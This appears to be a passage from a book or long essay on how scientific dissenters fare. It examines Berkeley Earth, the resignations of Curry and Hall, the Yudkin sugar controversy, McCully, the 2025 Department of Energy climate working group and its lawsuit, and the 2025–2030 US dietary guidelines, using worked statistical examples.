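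Robert Rohde, the lead scientist, and his colleagues gathered records from about 39,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups had used. When a station moved or changed its instruments, they split its record in two and treated the pieces as separate stations, so nobody had to decide how much to adjust the readings. Then they tested Muller's suspicions one at a time. Stations far from any town showed the same warming as the full set. Badly placed thermometers often read too high, but they did so throughout, and their trend matched that of well-placed ones. Starting with a random selection of stations made no real difference either.

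In October 2011 the team announced that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which closely matched the results of the groups Muller had doubted. The following July he wrote in the *New York Times* that he was a converted sceptic and that humans were almost entirely the cause. The team's evidence that humans were the cause was weaker than its evidence of warming. It had found that carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions together fit the temperature curve well, and that including changes in the sun did not improve the fit. A good fit does not prove a cause, and Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked on the earlier papers, considered the analysis far too simple. Other researchers had better evidence for the same conclusion, such as the cooling of the stratosphere.

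In March 2011 Anthony Watts, a blogger who had organised the photographs of American thermometers, promised to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found. He rejected the findings that October, partly because the team had publicised them before peer review. Many climate scientists were unimpressed because Muller had spent two years confirming what they had been saying for a decade. But the project met the definition of productive dissent, because it tested specific objections and produced a temperature record that other scientists use. Berkeley Earth still publishes one of the standard estimates of global temperature, and put 2024 at about 1.6°C above the late nineteenth century.

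### Why the outcomes differed

Berkeley Earth and the Nutrition Science Initiative could produce results that contradicted their founders within a few years because the thermometer records and metabolic wards they needed already existed. The founders also gave the work to people who had no stake in the founders being right. Hall's reputation would have survived either result, and Rohde was free to report that Muller's suspicions were wrong.

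Muller changed his mind and Taubes largely did not, and their characters may be only part of the reason. Muller's doubts concerned a short list of possible errors, and he had no objections left once each turned out to be harmless. The insulin hypothesis has more parts, and Hall's study tested some of them for four weeks in 17 men. The two sides seem not to have agreed beforehand how many extra calories burned a day would count as support, so one could see 57 as a refutation and the other as a promising start. Berkeley Earth also still had work to do afterwards, because a good temperature record is useful whatever it shows, whereas the Nutrition Science Initiative depended on donors who still wanted its question answered.

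The geologists succeeded, but only Irving more or less stuck to one belief until everybody else came round. Blackett and Runcorn had come to study the earth's field rather than to defend Wegener. Blackett began with a theory of magnetism that failed, and Runcorn preferred wandering poles for several years, but the measurements pushed them both towards drift. They also had a question that rocks could answer, and laboratories in which to spend ten years answering it. Smolin and his colleagues have had laboratories of a kind for much longer, and Lazaridis's money has kept them in the argument, but nobody knows how to make the measurement they need.

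These four programmes are not a fair sample of those dissenters have founded. Each is well known because it won, lost publicly or attracted a rich patron, and there must be others that ran out of money before they tested anything. None of the results persuaded determined opponents quickly. Most American geologists changed their minds only after seeing sea-floor evidence from outside the original groups. Watts and Ludwig both found reasons to reject results that went against them, though Ludwig's were considerably better because he could point to design flaws that a larger trial might have fixed.

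## Leaving and being pushed out

Dissenters with no rival programme to join sometimes disappear from their field. Former colleagues tend to explain the disappearance in a way that suits their side. Sympathisers say the field drove the person out, while opponents say the person wasn't very good or had lost interest. Either may be right, and four different events can look much the same from outside.

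| What happened | Who decided | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The dissenter resigned in protest | The dissenter | A secure post, an objection stated before or at the time of leaving, and no better offer that would explain the move |
| The dissenter changed topic | The dissenter, perhaps under pressure | Letters or statements from the time that give the reason, since the list of publications will not |
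| The dissenter lost a post or grant | An employer or funder | Reviewers' reports, and the fate of orthodox researchers with similar records |
| Nobody hired the dissenter | Hiring committees | Applications and shortlists, and the success rate of comparable orthodox candidates |

Dissenters who lose their posts or never get one have not exited in Hirschman's sense, because somebody else made the decision. But their absence makes a field appear more united, just as voluntary exit does.

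Comparing dissenters with similar people matters most when someone else decided whether they could stay. Most people with a doctorate in physics never get a permanent university post, whatever they think of string theory, so one critic's failure to get one is weak evidence that the criticism was the reason. The critic's own explanation is useful but may have changed over the years. It deserves more weight if the critic gave it at the time and if parts of it are unflattering to the critic.

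### Judith Curry's resignation

Curry resigned from a tenured professorship at the Georgia Institute of Technology on 1 January 2017, when she was 63. She accepts that people are warming the planet but thinks natural variation has played a larger part than most climate scientists believe. She explained in a blog post, *JC in transition* (2017), that her resignation was technically a retirement because she had to retire to draw her pension. She wanted to do other things and no longer needed the salary, but she called this the superficial reason for leaving.

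Her deeper reasons concerned universities and climate science. She thought climate researchers got grants, prestigious posts and easy publication only if their work went in approved directions, and she no longer knew what career advice to give her students. She had also grown bored with writing journal papers for perhaps 100 readers and arguing with reviewers who she thought usually knew less than she did. She considered trying to change the system from inside but decided that was "not the battle I want to fight".

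Barham, introducing Curry on a website about higher education, described the departure differently, writing that she resigned "under intense pressure". She did face pressure. Waldman reported in *Judith Curry retires, citing ‘craziness’ of climate science* (2017) that Democrats in Congress had investigated the source of her funding and that Michael Mann said climate science would be stronger without her. But nobody took her post away, and she reminded readers that a tenured professor could in principle do whatever she wanted.

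Her case is therefore closest to a resignation in protest, though it also fits a scientist near retirement age who wanted to run her own company. She and a colleague had founded a forecasting business in 2006, and by 2017 it employed seven other scientists with doctorates. She had an attractive alternative and expected little from complaining. In the game between a citizen and a government, the citizen is predicted to leave under those conditions. Her statement is fairly good evidence of her motives, since she made it at the time and included boredom among them. It is much weaker evidence that dissenters are punished in climate science, because it rests on her impressions and some conversations with young sceptics rather than a comparison of careers.

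Curry continued to criticise her former colleagues from outside, and in 2025 she helped write the same US government report as Christy and Spencer. Her departure may have mattered more to people at the start of their careers. Shortly before Curry left, a postdoctoral researcher in a neighbouring field asked her how to answer questions about global warming. Curry advised her to stay out of the debate unless she was ready to study it properly, which is sensible advice for someone without a permanent job. Curry told Waldman that she thought many scientists kept to their own narrow research and felt vaguely uneasy about the rest, but admitted that she did not know how many.

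Roger Pielke Jr., a University of Colorado professor who had worked with Curry, changed topic instead. He had argued that weather disasters were costing more mostly because people were putting more property in places exposed to them. Waldman writes that Pielke moved from climate research to the governance of sport after he also came under intense pressure. The only evidence that he had not simply come to prefer sport is his own account and the record of the attacks on him. Pielke thought Curry's departure would weaken climate science by removing someone who asked hard questions. Whether it did depends on how many of her questions other scientists would have taken up, and neither he nor Mann gave Waldman any evidence on that.

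### Two physicists outside physics departments

Peter Woit, now best known as a critic of string theory, left physics long before he criticised the theory publicly. He began a postdoc at Stony Brook, New York, in the autumn of 1984, just as Green and Schwarz's result was drawing physicists into string theory. In FirstPrinciples' *In conversation* (2025), he recalls that four years later there were very few jobs for mathematically minded theorists who did not want to work on strings. He thought he might do better among mathematicians and took a post at a mathematical institute in Berkeley.

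In 1989 Peter Woit moved to the mathematics department at Columbia University, where he later took a job that combined teaching with running the department's computers. He is still there, as a senior lecturer without tenure. His book criticizing string theory, *Not Even Wrong*, came out in 2006, about eighteen years after he left Stony Brook.

This order of events makes it unlikely that physicists shut Woit out because he had attacked string theory. His case is mostly one of never being hired, because, if his memory is right, he worked on the wrong subject. Personal taste also played a part, since he says he had talked more to mathematicians than to physicists at Stony Brook. Separating these causes would require knowing what happened to other theorists who finished in the same years. Some of his fellow students became senior string theorists, but a fair comparison would also include the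 string theorists who looked for jobs in 1988 without finding one.

The move probably made him a more persistent critic. His salary no longer depended on the opinion of particle theorists, and he has written a blog about their field for more than twenty years. He says that string theorists immediately explain his technical mistakes to him, so he has lost less contact with his opponents than most people who leave. He also says that many physicists agree with him but keep quiet because they fear for their grants and students' jobs.

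Sabine Hossenfelder lost her income from physics when her grants ended. Physics World's *Ask me anything* (2020) describes her as a research fellow in Frankfurt who led a group on emergent gravity, the idea that gravity arises from something more basic. In a 2024 video, she said she had learned what to put in a proposal to get it funded, and had won money for fashionable projects she did not believe in. She had hoped to do the research she cared about on the side, but never found the time. According to *Sabine Hossenfelder hangs it up and some personal thoughts* (2024), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, she finally applied for grants in the areas she wanted to work in, but was turned down and had no job without the money. She later added that she had not entirely left academic life, because she kept an unpaid affiliation with a centre in Munich and might apply again.

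Hossenfelder's story is useful because the same physicist succeeded with popular topics and failed with unpopular ones, so her ability can't explain the difference. But the proposals may have differed in quality, and refusals are common. If a funder accepts a quarter of all proposals, someone who submits three has a 42% chance of having all three rejected. Reviewers' reports on both sets of proposals would show whether they objected to the topic or to the plan. Hossenfelder has also made much broader claims, including that most publicly funded research is worthless. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Sabine Hossenfelder Asks If Science Is Dying. It’s Not* criticises her for such claims, and her experience in one small area of physics can't support them.

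### Counting jobs in quantum gravity

Hiring figures should be better evidence than two careers, but very few exist. In his 2006 book, Smolin counted only three assistant professors whom American research universities had hired in the previous fifteen years to work on quantum gravity outside string theory, all in the same group. If he is right, a young American who wanted to work on loop quantum gravity had, in practice, one possible employer.

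Smolin's figure does not include the number of applicants. If 30 qualified candidates had competed for those three posts, and 500 string theorists for 50, both groups would have had a one in ten chance. If 60 had competed for the three, their chances would have been half as good, but Carroll's explanation, that hiring committees found string theorists' results more interesting, could still account for the gap. The number of applicants would also be hard to interpret, because sensible students avoid a subject with few jobs.

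No comparable count seems to have appeared since. Particle theorists post news of faculty offers on a website they call the rumour mill, and someone could use it to classify recent appointments by subject. But a list of appointments would leave out unsuccessful applicants and would probably miss some jobs in gravity research. Woit said in 2025 that many people had moved away from string theory and that even Edward Witten, its most eminent figure, rarely published on it any more. This is one critic's impression, and it does not mean that departments have started to hire researchers from rival programmes.

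### John Yudkin and the case against sugar

John Yudkin is the best-known dissenter in nutrition science, and people often tell his story as a tragedy. He held a chair at Queen Elizabeth College in London from 1945 and built its nutrition department. From the late 1950s he argued that sugar was a more likely cause of heart disease than fat. He retired in 1971 to write *Pure, White and Deadly*, which came out the following year.

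According to Leslie's *The Sugar Conspiracy* (2016), a long *Guardian* article, leading nutritionists and the food industry together destroyed Yudkin's reputation. His college broke a promise to let him keep using its research facilities, and he died in 1995 disappointed and largely forgotten. Winkler (2013), in *Pure, White and Deadly*, a short article about Yudkin's book of the same name, adds that Ancel Keys ridiculed the book in public and that others ignored it. A 1994 British government report on heart disease had a section on carbohydrates, but none of its 414 references were to Yudkin.

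Yudkin was not completely shut out, however. When the book appeared, he was on the government's advisory panel on diet and heart disease. The panel's 1974 report included a note in which he objected that it had exaggerated the role of fat and played down that of sugar. Most of the other dissenters in this history never got a formal note of dissent into an official report.

Yudkin's evidence was also weak. *RE* (2016), a long blog post replying to Leslie, goes through Yudkin's papers one by one. In 1957 he published correlations between national diets and heart disease, without a proper statistical analysis. In 1964 he reported that patients who had recently had heart attacks, or who had diseased arteries in their legs, ate nearly twice as much sugar as other people. The interviewers knew which people were ill, which could have influenced the answers they recorded. A second study in 1967 avoided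 this by letting people fill in the questionnaire themselves, but neither study took smoking into account.

Smoking could create a link between sugar and heart disease even if sugar were harmless. Imagine 1,000 smokers, of whom 600 eat a lot of sugar, and 1,000 non-smokers, of whom 300 do. Suppose that 6% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have a heart attack, whatever they eat. The 900 people who eat a lot of sugar will have 42 heart attacks, a rate of 4.7%, and the other 1,100 will have 38, a rate of 3.5%. A researcher who did not ask about smoking would conclude that sugar raises the risk by about a third. Studies published in 1968 and 1970 found that smokers did eat more sugar.

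Other researchers could not reproduce Yudkin's main result. One group gave his questionnaire to more than 1,200 men, compared with 70 in his study, and did not find the difference he had reported. A study that recorded men's diets and then tracked who became ill also found no significant effect of sugar. Like Yudkin, Keys had only observational evidence, but he tried to separate the effects of fat and sugar mathematically, which Yudkin apparently never did.

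Both accounts can be largely true. Yudkin's colleagues may have treated him shabbily, and they also had good reasons to doubt his claim. He seems to have retired by choice, at about 60, rather than losing his chair for his views, but he later lost his laboratory and much of his influence. Public health advice has since moved some way towards him. In 2015 the World Health Organization told people to get less than 10% of their calories from added and similar sugars, but mainly to prevent tooth decay and weight gain. No randomised trial has yet shown that eating less sugar prevents heart attacks.

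### The sugar industry's money

In 2016, sugar industry documents seemed to support the tragic version. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) showed that an industry group, the Sugar Research Foundation, had paid for a review of the evidence on diet and heart disease. Three Harvard nutritionists, Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare, published the review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. They blamed fat and cholesterol, played down the evidence against sugar, and did not disclose the payment of $6,500, about $50,000 in 2016 dollars. Stanton Glantz says in Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* that this delayed a scientific consensus on sugar and heart disease for decades.

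The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) argued in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* that the documents did not support such claims. The order of events is central to their case, as CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) explains. Hegsted's group had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study, though the result went against its interests. The sugar industry heard about the findings and then paid the same scientists to review the literature. Food companies funded researchers on both sides at the time, and journals did not yet require authors to disclose such payments.

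Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz replied in a 2018 letter, *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, that the Harvard reviewers had judged studies of sugar more harshly than studies of fat, whatever the reviewers had believed beforehand. They also denied having concluded that the review changed the course of nutrition policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered by quoting team members' remarks to journalists, including the one about decades of delay. They added that nobody had produced evidence that the review would have been different without the money.

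Kearns and colleagues are more convincing about the review itself. Its authors should have applied one standard to all the evidence, and readers would have wanted to know who was paying. But Johns and Oppenheimer are more convincing about its consequences. The American Heart Association had already advised people to eat less saturated fat before the review came out, and Yudkin's failed replications would have hurt him in any case. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that the industry had also quietly funded Keys from 1944, nine years before he linked fat to heart disease. The money is therefore very unlikely to have led him to the theory, although it may have made him more sympathetic to the industry.

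These documents show that the sugar industry secretly paid for an attack on the case against sugar, which made it harder for readers to judge the dispute. None of them shows that the industry caused Yudkin to lose his post.

### George Mann and Kilmer McCully

George Mann, a physician and biochemist at Vanderbilt University, had stronger evidence for doubting that dietary fat caused heart disease. In the early 1960s he examined 400 Maasai men in what is now Tanzania. They lived largely on milk and meat, but had low cholesterol and almost no sign of heart disease. In 1972 he published autopsies of 50 Maasai men, which complicated his argument. Their arteries were about as thickened as those of old American men, but also unusually wide, so blood could still pass. Mann suggested that the men's physical fitness had protected them. In 1977 he attacked the whole theory in the *New England Journal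 of Medicine*.

Mann later said that he lost his federal research funding because he opposed Keys, though he kept his professorship. Comparing reviewers' scores for his applications from before and after he spoke out would help test this claim. A sudden drop, with no change in the quality of his proposals, would support it, while a gradual decline could have other explanations, such as the growing number of applicants.

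Kilmer McCully's losses were more serious. He was a pathologist at Harvard and the Massachusetts General Hospital, and in 1969 he described two children who had died with badly damaged arteries. They had different inherited disorders, but both disorders had raised the level of homocysteine, an amino acid, in the blood. McCully proposed that homocysteine also damages arteries in people without these disorders, and that a lack of B vitamins can raise its level. This suggested that cholesterol might not be the main cause of heart disease.

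In the late 1970s McCully lost his hospital post and his Harvard appointment, and he spent about two years looking for another research job. By his account, the hospital told him that he had not proved his theory. That was true, but few pathologists of the time had proved theirs. His dismissal looks like punishment for dissent, but it could also have been an ordinary decision about an untenured researcher. To tell which, we would need to know how the department treated colleagues who brought in similar amounts of grant money and whose ideas were equally unproven but more popular.

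Other scientists took up the idea without him. In 1992 a Harvard study of nearly 15,000 male doctors linked the highest homocysteine levels to about three times the usual risk of a heart attack. By then McCully was working at a veterans' hospital in Rhode Island. His dismissal may have delayed this research, but so did the lack of a convenient blood test until the 1980s. Trials then tested his theory directly. In one with 5,522 patients, reported in 2006, B vitamins lowered homocysteine but did not significantly reduce the combined number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. McCully was probably wrong about how much heart disease homocysteine causes, but his dissent was productive, though it ended his career at Harvard.

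### How departures change an average

Departures from one side can inflate a consensus and shift an average estimate. Suppose a survey asks 100 AI researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is, and 70 say 20% while 30 say 1%. The mean is 14.3%. The table shows how the mean changes if some of them leave before the next survey and everyone who stays gives the same answer.

| Who leaves | Researchers left | Share who say 1% | Mean |
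|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 30% | 14.3% |
| 20 who say 1% | 80 | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| 20 who say 20% | 80 | 37.5% | 12.9% |
| 20 from each group | 60 | 16.7% | 16.8% |

A journalist comparing the surveys could report that researchers had become more worried, or less worried, though nobody had changed their mind. If *d* people whose average answer is *x* leave a group of *N* people whose mean is *m*, the mean changes by *d*(*m* − *x*)/(*N* − *d*). When 20 people who say 1% leave, the mean rises by 20 × 13.3/80, or 3.3 points. When 20 who say 20% leave, it falls by 20 × 5.7/80, or 1.4 points, because their answer was closer to the mean. If 20 people leave each group, the mean still rises, because the smaller group loses two thirds of its members and the larger one less than a third.

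The median, the middle person's answer, is 20% in every row. It is steadier than the mean in this example, but it doesn't show that the minority has shrunk. Reporting the whole spread of answers is safer than reporting either figure alone.

Researchers can detect this kind of change by surveying the same people each time. If 20 people who say 1% leave, the 80 who answer both surveys have a mean of 17.6% in both years, which shows that the apparent rise came from departures. This works whether the missing people resigned, changed topic or lost their grants, because their names are on the earlier list.

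It fails for people no department ever hired. If hiring committees had turned away the same 20 people at the start, the first survey would already have given 17.6%, and later surveys would have shown no change to explain. Finding them would require surveying everyone who completed a doctorate in the field, wherever they now work. Those who left long ago may have stopped following the evidence, so it would be reasonable to report their answers separately.

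## Appealing to the public and to governments

Dissenters who cannot persuade their colleagues, or cannot get them to listen, can appeal to a newspaper, a court or a minister. Hirschman's definition of voice covered petitions to a higher authority and attempts to stir up public opinion, but it applies awkwardly to scientific disputes. A transport minister can check complaints about late trains by going to the station, whereas an energy minister who hears that climate models exaggerate warming has no such way to check, and may have political reasons for hoping that it is true.

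Appealing to outsiders can also give a critic more power. A research field doesn't need most of its critics, so specialists can ignore them. But an official who controls grants, posts or regulations can make specialists answer a critic, whether or not the critic's arguments have improved.

Appealing to the public and to governments can be a good thing, because colleagues sometimes refuse a fair hearing, and the public pays for the research and is affected by the advice. In the late 1980s, American AIDS patients and their supporters demonstrated outside government agencies for earlier access to experimental drugs and for trials that sick people could realistically join. Officials granted much of this, and some of the researchers later agreed that the changes had improved the trials.

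Appealing to governments is dangerous because officials can adopt a view without testing it. The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko won Stalin's support for his claim that crops pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings. In 1948 the government suppressed ordinary genetics, and Soviet biologists could not freely return to it until the mid-1960s. In 2025 and 2026, officials in the United States took up dissenting views on climate and diet, though nothing as drastic as the Soviet suppression has happened there.

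### The Department of Energy's climate working group

Chris Wright, who ran an oilfield services company before becoming US energy secretary in 2025, thought the press exaggerated climate change. In March he met Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *Why I Helped Organize the Department of Energy’s Climate Report*, Fisher recalls that Wright planned to confront "the gatekeepers head-on" and had a list of the scientists he wanted. They were John Christy and Roy Spencer, who had built the satellite temperature record; Judith Curry; Ross McKitrick, the economist who had attacked the hockey stick graph; and Steven Koonin, a physicist who had served in the department under President Obama.

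Wright wrote that constant agreement was not his reason for choosing the five and that he exerted no control over their conclusions. He may well have left their conclusions alone, but he hardly needed to control them, since all five had already said publicly that most specialists were too alarmed. Under Miller's conditions, agreement among five people is weak evidence when one politician picked them for a shared outlook.

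Curry (2025) explained on her blog that she joined because she saw a chance to reach an important audience. She worried about the short deadline and was at first unsure whether she would put her name to the result. The five wrote about 150 pages in two months. Eight of the department's scientists and administrators then reviewed the draft, and Curry says the group made fairly minor changes in response. RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026), which draws on emails that a court later released, calls the changes trivial.

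The department published the report on 29 July 2025. The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. According to the Department of Energy's *Climate* page, they concluded that the warming would do less economic damage than people commonly believe, that aggressive emissions cuts might do more harm than good, and that American policy would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate.

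More than 85 climate experts organised themselves to reply within the department's 30-day comment period and produced over 400 pages. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) summarises their objections. The table lists some of these objections beside the claims they answer.

| Subject | Working group | Dessler and Kopp |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | American records show no increase | Nobody expected more of them to reach the United States, but they are becoming stronger and wetter |
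| Drought | American records show no increase | The group counted only low rainfall. Heat also dries out soil and rivers, and such droughts have worsened in the West |
| Sea level | No obvious acceleration | The global rate rose from about 2 mm a year in 1992 to 4.6 mm in 2024, and American tide gauges taken together also show acceleration |
| Climate models | They warm too much, for example in the Corn Belt | The Corn Belt covers under 1% of the planet. Across the Northern Hemisphere, models are too warm about as often as too cool |
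| Farming | More carbon dioxide and warmth will benefit American crops on balance | Heat and drying will outweigh the benefit of extra carbon dioxide |

Both sides are right about the number of hurricanes that reach the American coast, but that number provides very little evidence about whether they have become more frequent. Suppose 17 hurricanes strike in an average decade. The count will typically vary by about four either way by chance alone, while a 10% increase would add fewer than two. Detecting such an increase with the usual confidence by comparing two equal periods would require each period to last about 500 years. A flat record is therefore no evidence that American hurricanes have become more frequent, and hardly any evidence that they haven't.

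The claim about undetectable effects has a different weakness. Dessler and Kopp answer that stabilising the climate takes many actions, each of which helps a little. No government would notice if one taxpayer stopped paying, but that does not make taxes pointless. The working group's remark matters more if other countries would do nothing regardless of what the United States did, and whether they would is a question about diplomacy.

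Dessler and Kopp also found that nearly 11% of the working group's citations were to its own members' work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science. Five authors covering so many subjects would probably cite themselves more than hundreds would, so the figure reflects the group's size more than its honesty. Dessler and Kopp acknowledged that the reviewers on their own side, who had 30 days, had surely made errors too.

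### The reply that never came

Wright's five scientists promised to answer their critics. In *Some Thoughts on Our DOE Report Regarding CO2 Impacts*, Spencer (2025) called them the "Red Team" and said they would correct any mistakes. Curry complained that the IPCC had ignored comments from people like her, and said the group would treat criticism as a chance to learn. In September, her blog post *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (Climate Etc., 2025) discussed 100 comments that the climate news website Carbon Brief had collected from 56 scientists. She thought several of them were worth considering in a revised version of the report.

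By then two campaigning organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued the department. They filed on 12 August, accusing it of breaking the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees of outside advisers to work in the open and include a fair balance of views. In its complaint the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) objected that the department had kept the group secret for months and had chosen every member for being sceptical.

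The department disbanded the group within weeks, according to *Koonin providing clarity on climate?*, a climate blog post from the time by And Then There's Physics. On 17 September Judge William Young declined to halt the group's work, but he ruled that it was not exempt from the law. In January 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, Young made the department release disputed emails and the names of the people who had reviewed the draft. In his final judgment on 30 January, he declared that the law had applied to the group all along and that the release of the records had repaired the harm, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

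McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, says that the court suspended the group's work and that the court's conditions still prevent the five from answering the comments or publishing a revised report as a group. The court records do not support the first claim, since Young refused to halt the work and the department ended it. But the department might not have done so without the lawsuit, so McKitrick has some reason to say that litigation shut down the debate.

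He also rejects the charge of secrecy. IPCC authors and journal referees have to keep drafts and comments confidential, he says, whereas his group expected the department to publish both its draft and the public's comments. That is fair as a point about the review, but the emails show that the group was less open about how it worked. A few days after publication, Koonin urged his colleagues to keep most of their messages off their department email addresses because the public could request anything sent there. Critics also complained that the group was one-sided. Its five members shared an outlook, which is not how the IPCC staffs its chapters.

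In February 2026 Christy, Koonin and McKitrick debated Dessler in person at the University of Texas. Gavin Schmidt's hostile account, *Koonin's Continuing Calumnies* (2026), describes the event as a rehash of the report. The department's web page was still inviting comments that May, although the department had long since disbanded the group that was supposed to answer them.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

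In 2007 the Supreme Court told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide from the science whether greenhouse gases endanger the public. In 2009 the EPA found that they do, and this endangerment finding became the legal basis for limits on emissions from cars. The EPA proposed to repeal the finding on the day the working group's report came out. Fisher notes that the proposal cited the report extensively. McKitrick says that the group's five members never met the people who wrote the proposal and had asked for the report to be published separately so that readers would not confuse the two projects.

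In September 2025 a committee of the National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. The EPA went ahead with the repeal on 12 February 2026 but dropped the scientific argument. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* that the final version relies on legal arguments, chiefly that Congress never gave the agency power to regulate cars for the sake of the global climate.

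The EPA also stated that it was not relying on the working group's report for any part of its decision. RealClimate's *EPA's final ruling on CO2* (2026) took this to mean that the agency had abandoned the report. McKitrick replies that an agency without authority over greenhouse gases should neither accept nor reject a report about them. The text RealClimate quotes supports both readings, because the EPA gave legal reasons and also mentioned "concerns raised by some commenters". Young's judgment, two weeks earlier, may also have mattered, because a report from an improperly formed committee would have been easy to challenge in court.

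The EPA does make one argument in the repeal that resembles the working group's, which is that emission limits on American vehicles make too little difference to the climate to be worth having. RealClimate points out that this argument depends on climate modelling, whereas Curry had said that the report made it hard to consider global models fit for any policy purpose.

Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes two lawsuits against the repeal, one by 17 health and environmental organisations and one by 24 states along with cities and counties. In mid-August 2026 the appeals court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). The blog belongs to Anthony Watts, who rejected Berkeley Earth's findings, and the post attributes the delay to frivolous motions.

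### Taubes, Teicholz and the case for butter

Gary Taubes took the argument about dietary fat to the public long before he founded the Nutrition Science Initiative. In 2001 he wrote a long article in *Science* about how thin the evidence for low-fat diets was. His cover story in the *New York Times Magazine* the next year reached far more people. In it, he suggested that Americans had grown fatter because they had replaced fat with starch and sugar, and that Robert Atkins, a diet doctor whom most nutritionists dismissed, might have been right. Some of the scientists he had interviewed complained that he had made them sound like supporters of the Atkins diet.

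Nina Teicholz, also a journalist, argued in *The Big Fat Surprise* (2014) that Ancel Keys and his allies had pushed a weak hypothesis about saturated fat into official policy, and that butter, meat and cheese belong in a healthy diet. In 2015 she wrote in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, that the expert committee behind the next federal dietary guidelines had not systematically reviewed the evidence on saturated fat. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that campaigns on diet, organised a letter from more than 170 people, many of them scientists, calling for the article to be retracted. The journal asked two outside experts to examine the article, corrected several errors and declined to retract it.

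Both writers found gaps in the evidence, most of which Edward Ahrens had pointed out decades earlier. They were less careful about their own conclusions. Weak evidence that butter causes heart attacks does not show that butter is safe, and the trials that Cochrane reviewed in 2020 suggest some benefit from eating less saturated fat.

Their campaigns nevertheless led to useful work. John Arnold heard Taubes on a podcast, got in touch, and went on to fund the Nutrition Science Initiative's trials. Teicholz and her supporters lobbied Congress, which in 2015 set aside $1 million for a National Academies review of how the government writes its dietary guidelines. The reviewers recommended a more open process and stricter methods, but Congress had not asked them whether saturated fat is harmful.

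### The dietary guidelines for 2025–2030

Every five years the federal government revises its dietary guidelines, which affect what schools and the armed forces serve. An outside committee of scientists normally reviews the evidence first. The committee for the latest edition reported in December 2024. A month later Donald Trump returned to the presidency. His health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against processed food and seed oils.

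The administration set the committee's report aside, as the National Law Review recounts, and on 7 January 2026 it issued ten pages of advice to eat "real food". It relied on a new set of reviews called the Scientific Foundation. HHS and USDA, the two departments responsible, say that the National Institutes of Health gave each review to two independent referees. Close Concerns' *The US Department of Agriculture publishes a new dietary guideline for 2025-2030* notes that the document disclosed financial ties to the beef, pork and dairy industries. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't prove that the reviewers misread the trials, just as Alfred Harper's consulting work in 1980 didn't prove that he had misread the evidence.

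| Subject | Expert committee | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated fat | Under 10% of calories | The same limit, with butter and beef tallow among the suggested cooking fats |
| Dairy | Mostly low-fat or fat-free | Full-fat |
| Protein | More from beans, peas and lentils | 1.2 to 1.6 grams a day per kilogram of body weight, up from the usual 0.8, with meat prominent |
| Added sugar | Under 10% of calories | No amount is part of a healthy diet, and no meal should contain more than 10 grams |
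| Highly processed food | Agree on a definition before giving advice | Avoid it |

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI) says that the two departments rejected more than half of the committee's recommendations. On saturated fat, which Taubes and Teicholz had fought over for years, the officials kept the committee's limit but changed the foods they recommended. The Nutrition Source's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, from Harvard's school of public health, points out that the limit contradicts the pictures of steak, butter and whole milk.

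The limit is tight. Ten per cent of 2,000 calories is 200 calories, or about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk, which would meet the guidelines' dairy target, contain about 14 grams, and a tablespoon of butter has another 7. That leaves about one gram for the rest of the day, less than an egg contains.

Medical organisations were less hostile than one might expect. The American Medical Association applauded the warnings about processed food, sugary drinks and salt. The American Heart Association gave general support but worried that the advice on red meat would lead people to exceed the limit on saturated fat. The American Society for Nutrition, the main professional society, backed the emphasis on whole foods in *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* but objected to the process. It thought setting aside the committee's report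 would damage confidence in nutrition science and make proper scientific discussion harder.

### Effects on mainstream scientists

Kevin Hall, who led the first big study for Taubes's organisation, should have done well under Kennedy. In 2019 he reported that people ate more and gained weight on ultra-processed food, which is made largely from industrial ingredients. Kennedy blames such food for much chronic disease. Hall wrote to Kennedy and the incoming NIH director that the movement's growing support had been "music to my ears", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

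However, Hall's next study suggested that ultra-processed food is not addictive in the way some drugs are, as Daily Intake, a food law blog, explains. The researchers scanned the brains of fifty people after they drank a milkshake high in fat and sugar and found, on average, no significant surge of dopamine, which addictive drugs release in large amounts. On 16 April 2025 Hall announced his early retirement after 21 years at the NIH. In a statement quoted by Medical Device Network, he said the agency had censored the reporting of his research because the findings did not fully support agency leaders' "preconceived narratives" about food addiction. A health department spokesman denied this, according to *Top NIH Nutrition Researcher Quits, Citing Censorship Under Kennedy* (2025).

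Hall set out his concerns in a letter before he left. Consumed's *MAHA Just Cost the NIH Its Star Nutrition Researcher* reports that nobody answered it. The government's offer of early retirement was about to expire, and he took it partly to keep his family's health insurance. His case looks like a resignation in protest, though he might have waited longer without the offer. His statement is good evidence of why he left, because he made it at the time and mentioned the insurance. Without seeing what officials changed, it is harder to say whether they censored him.

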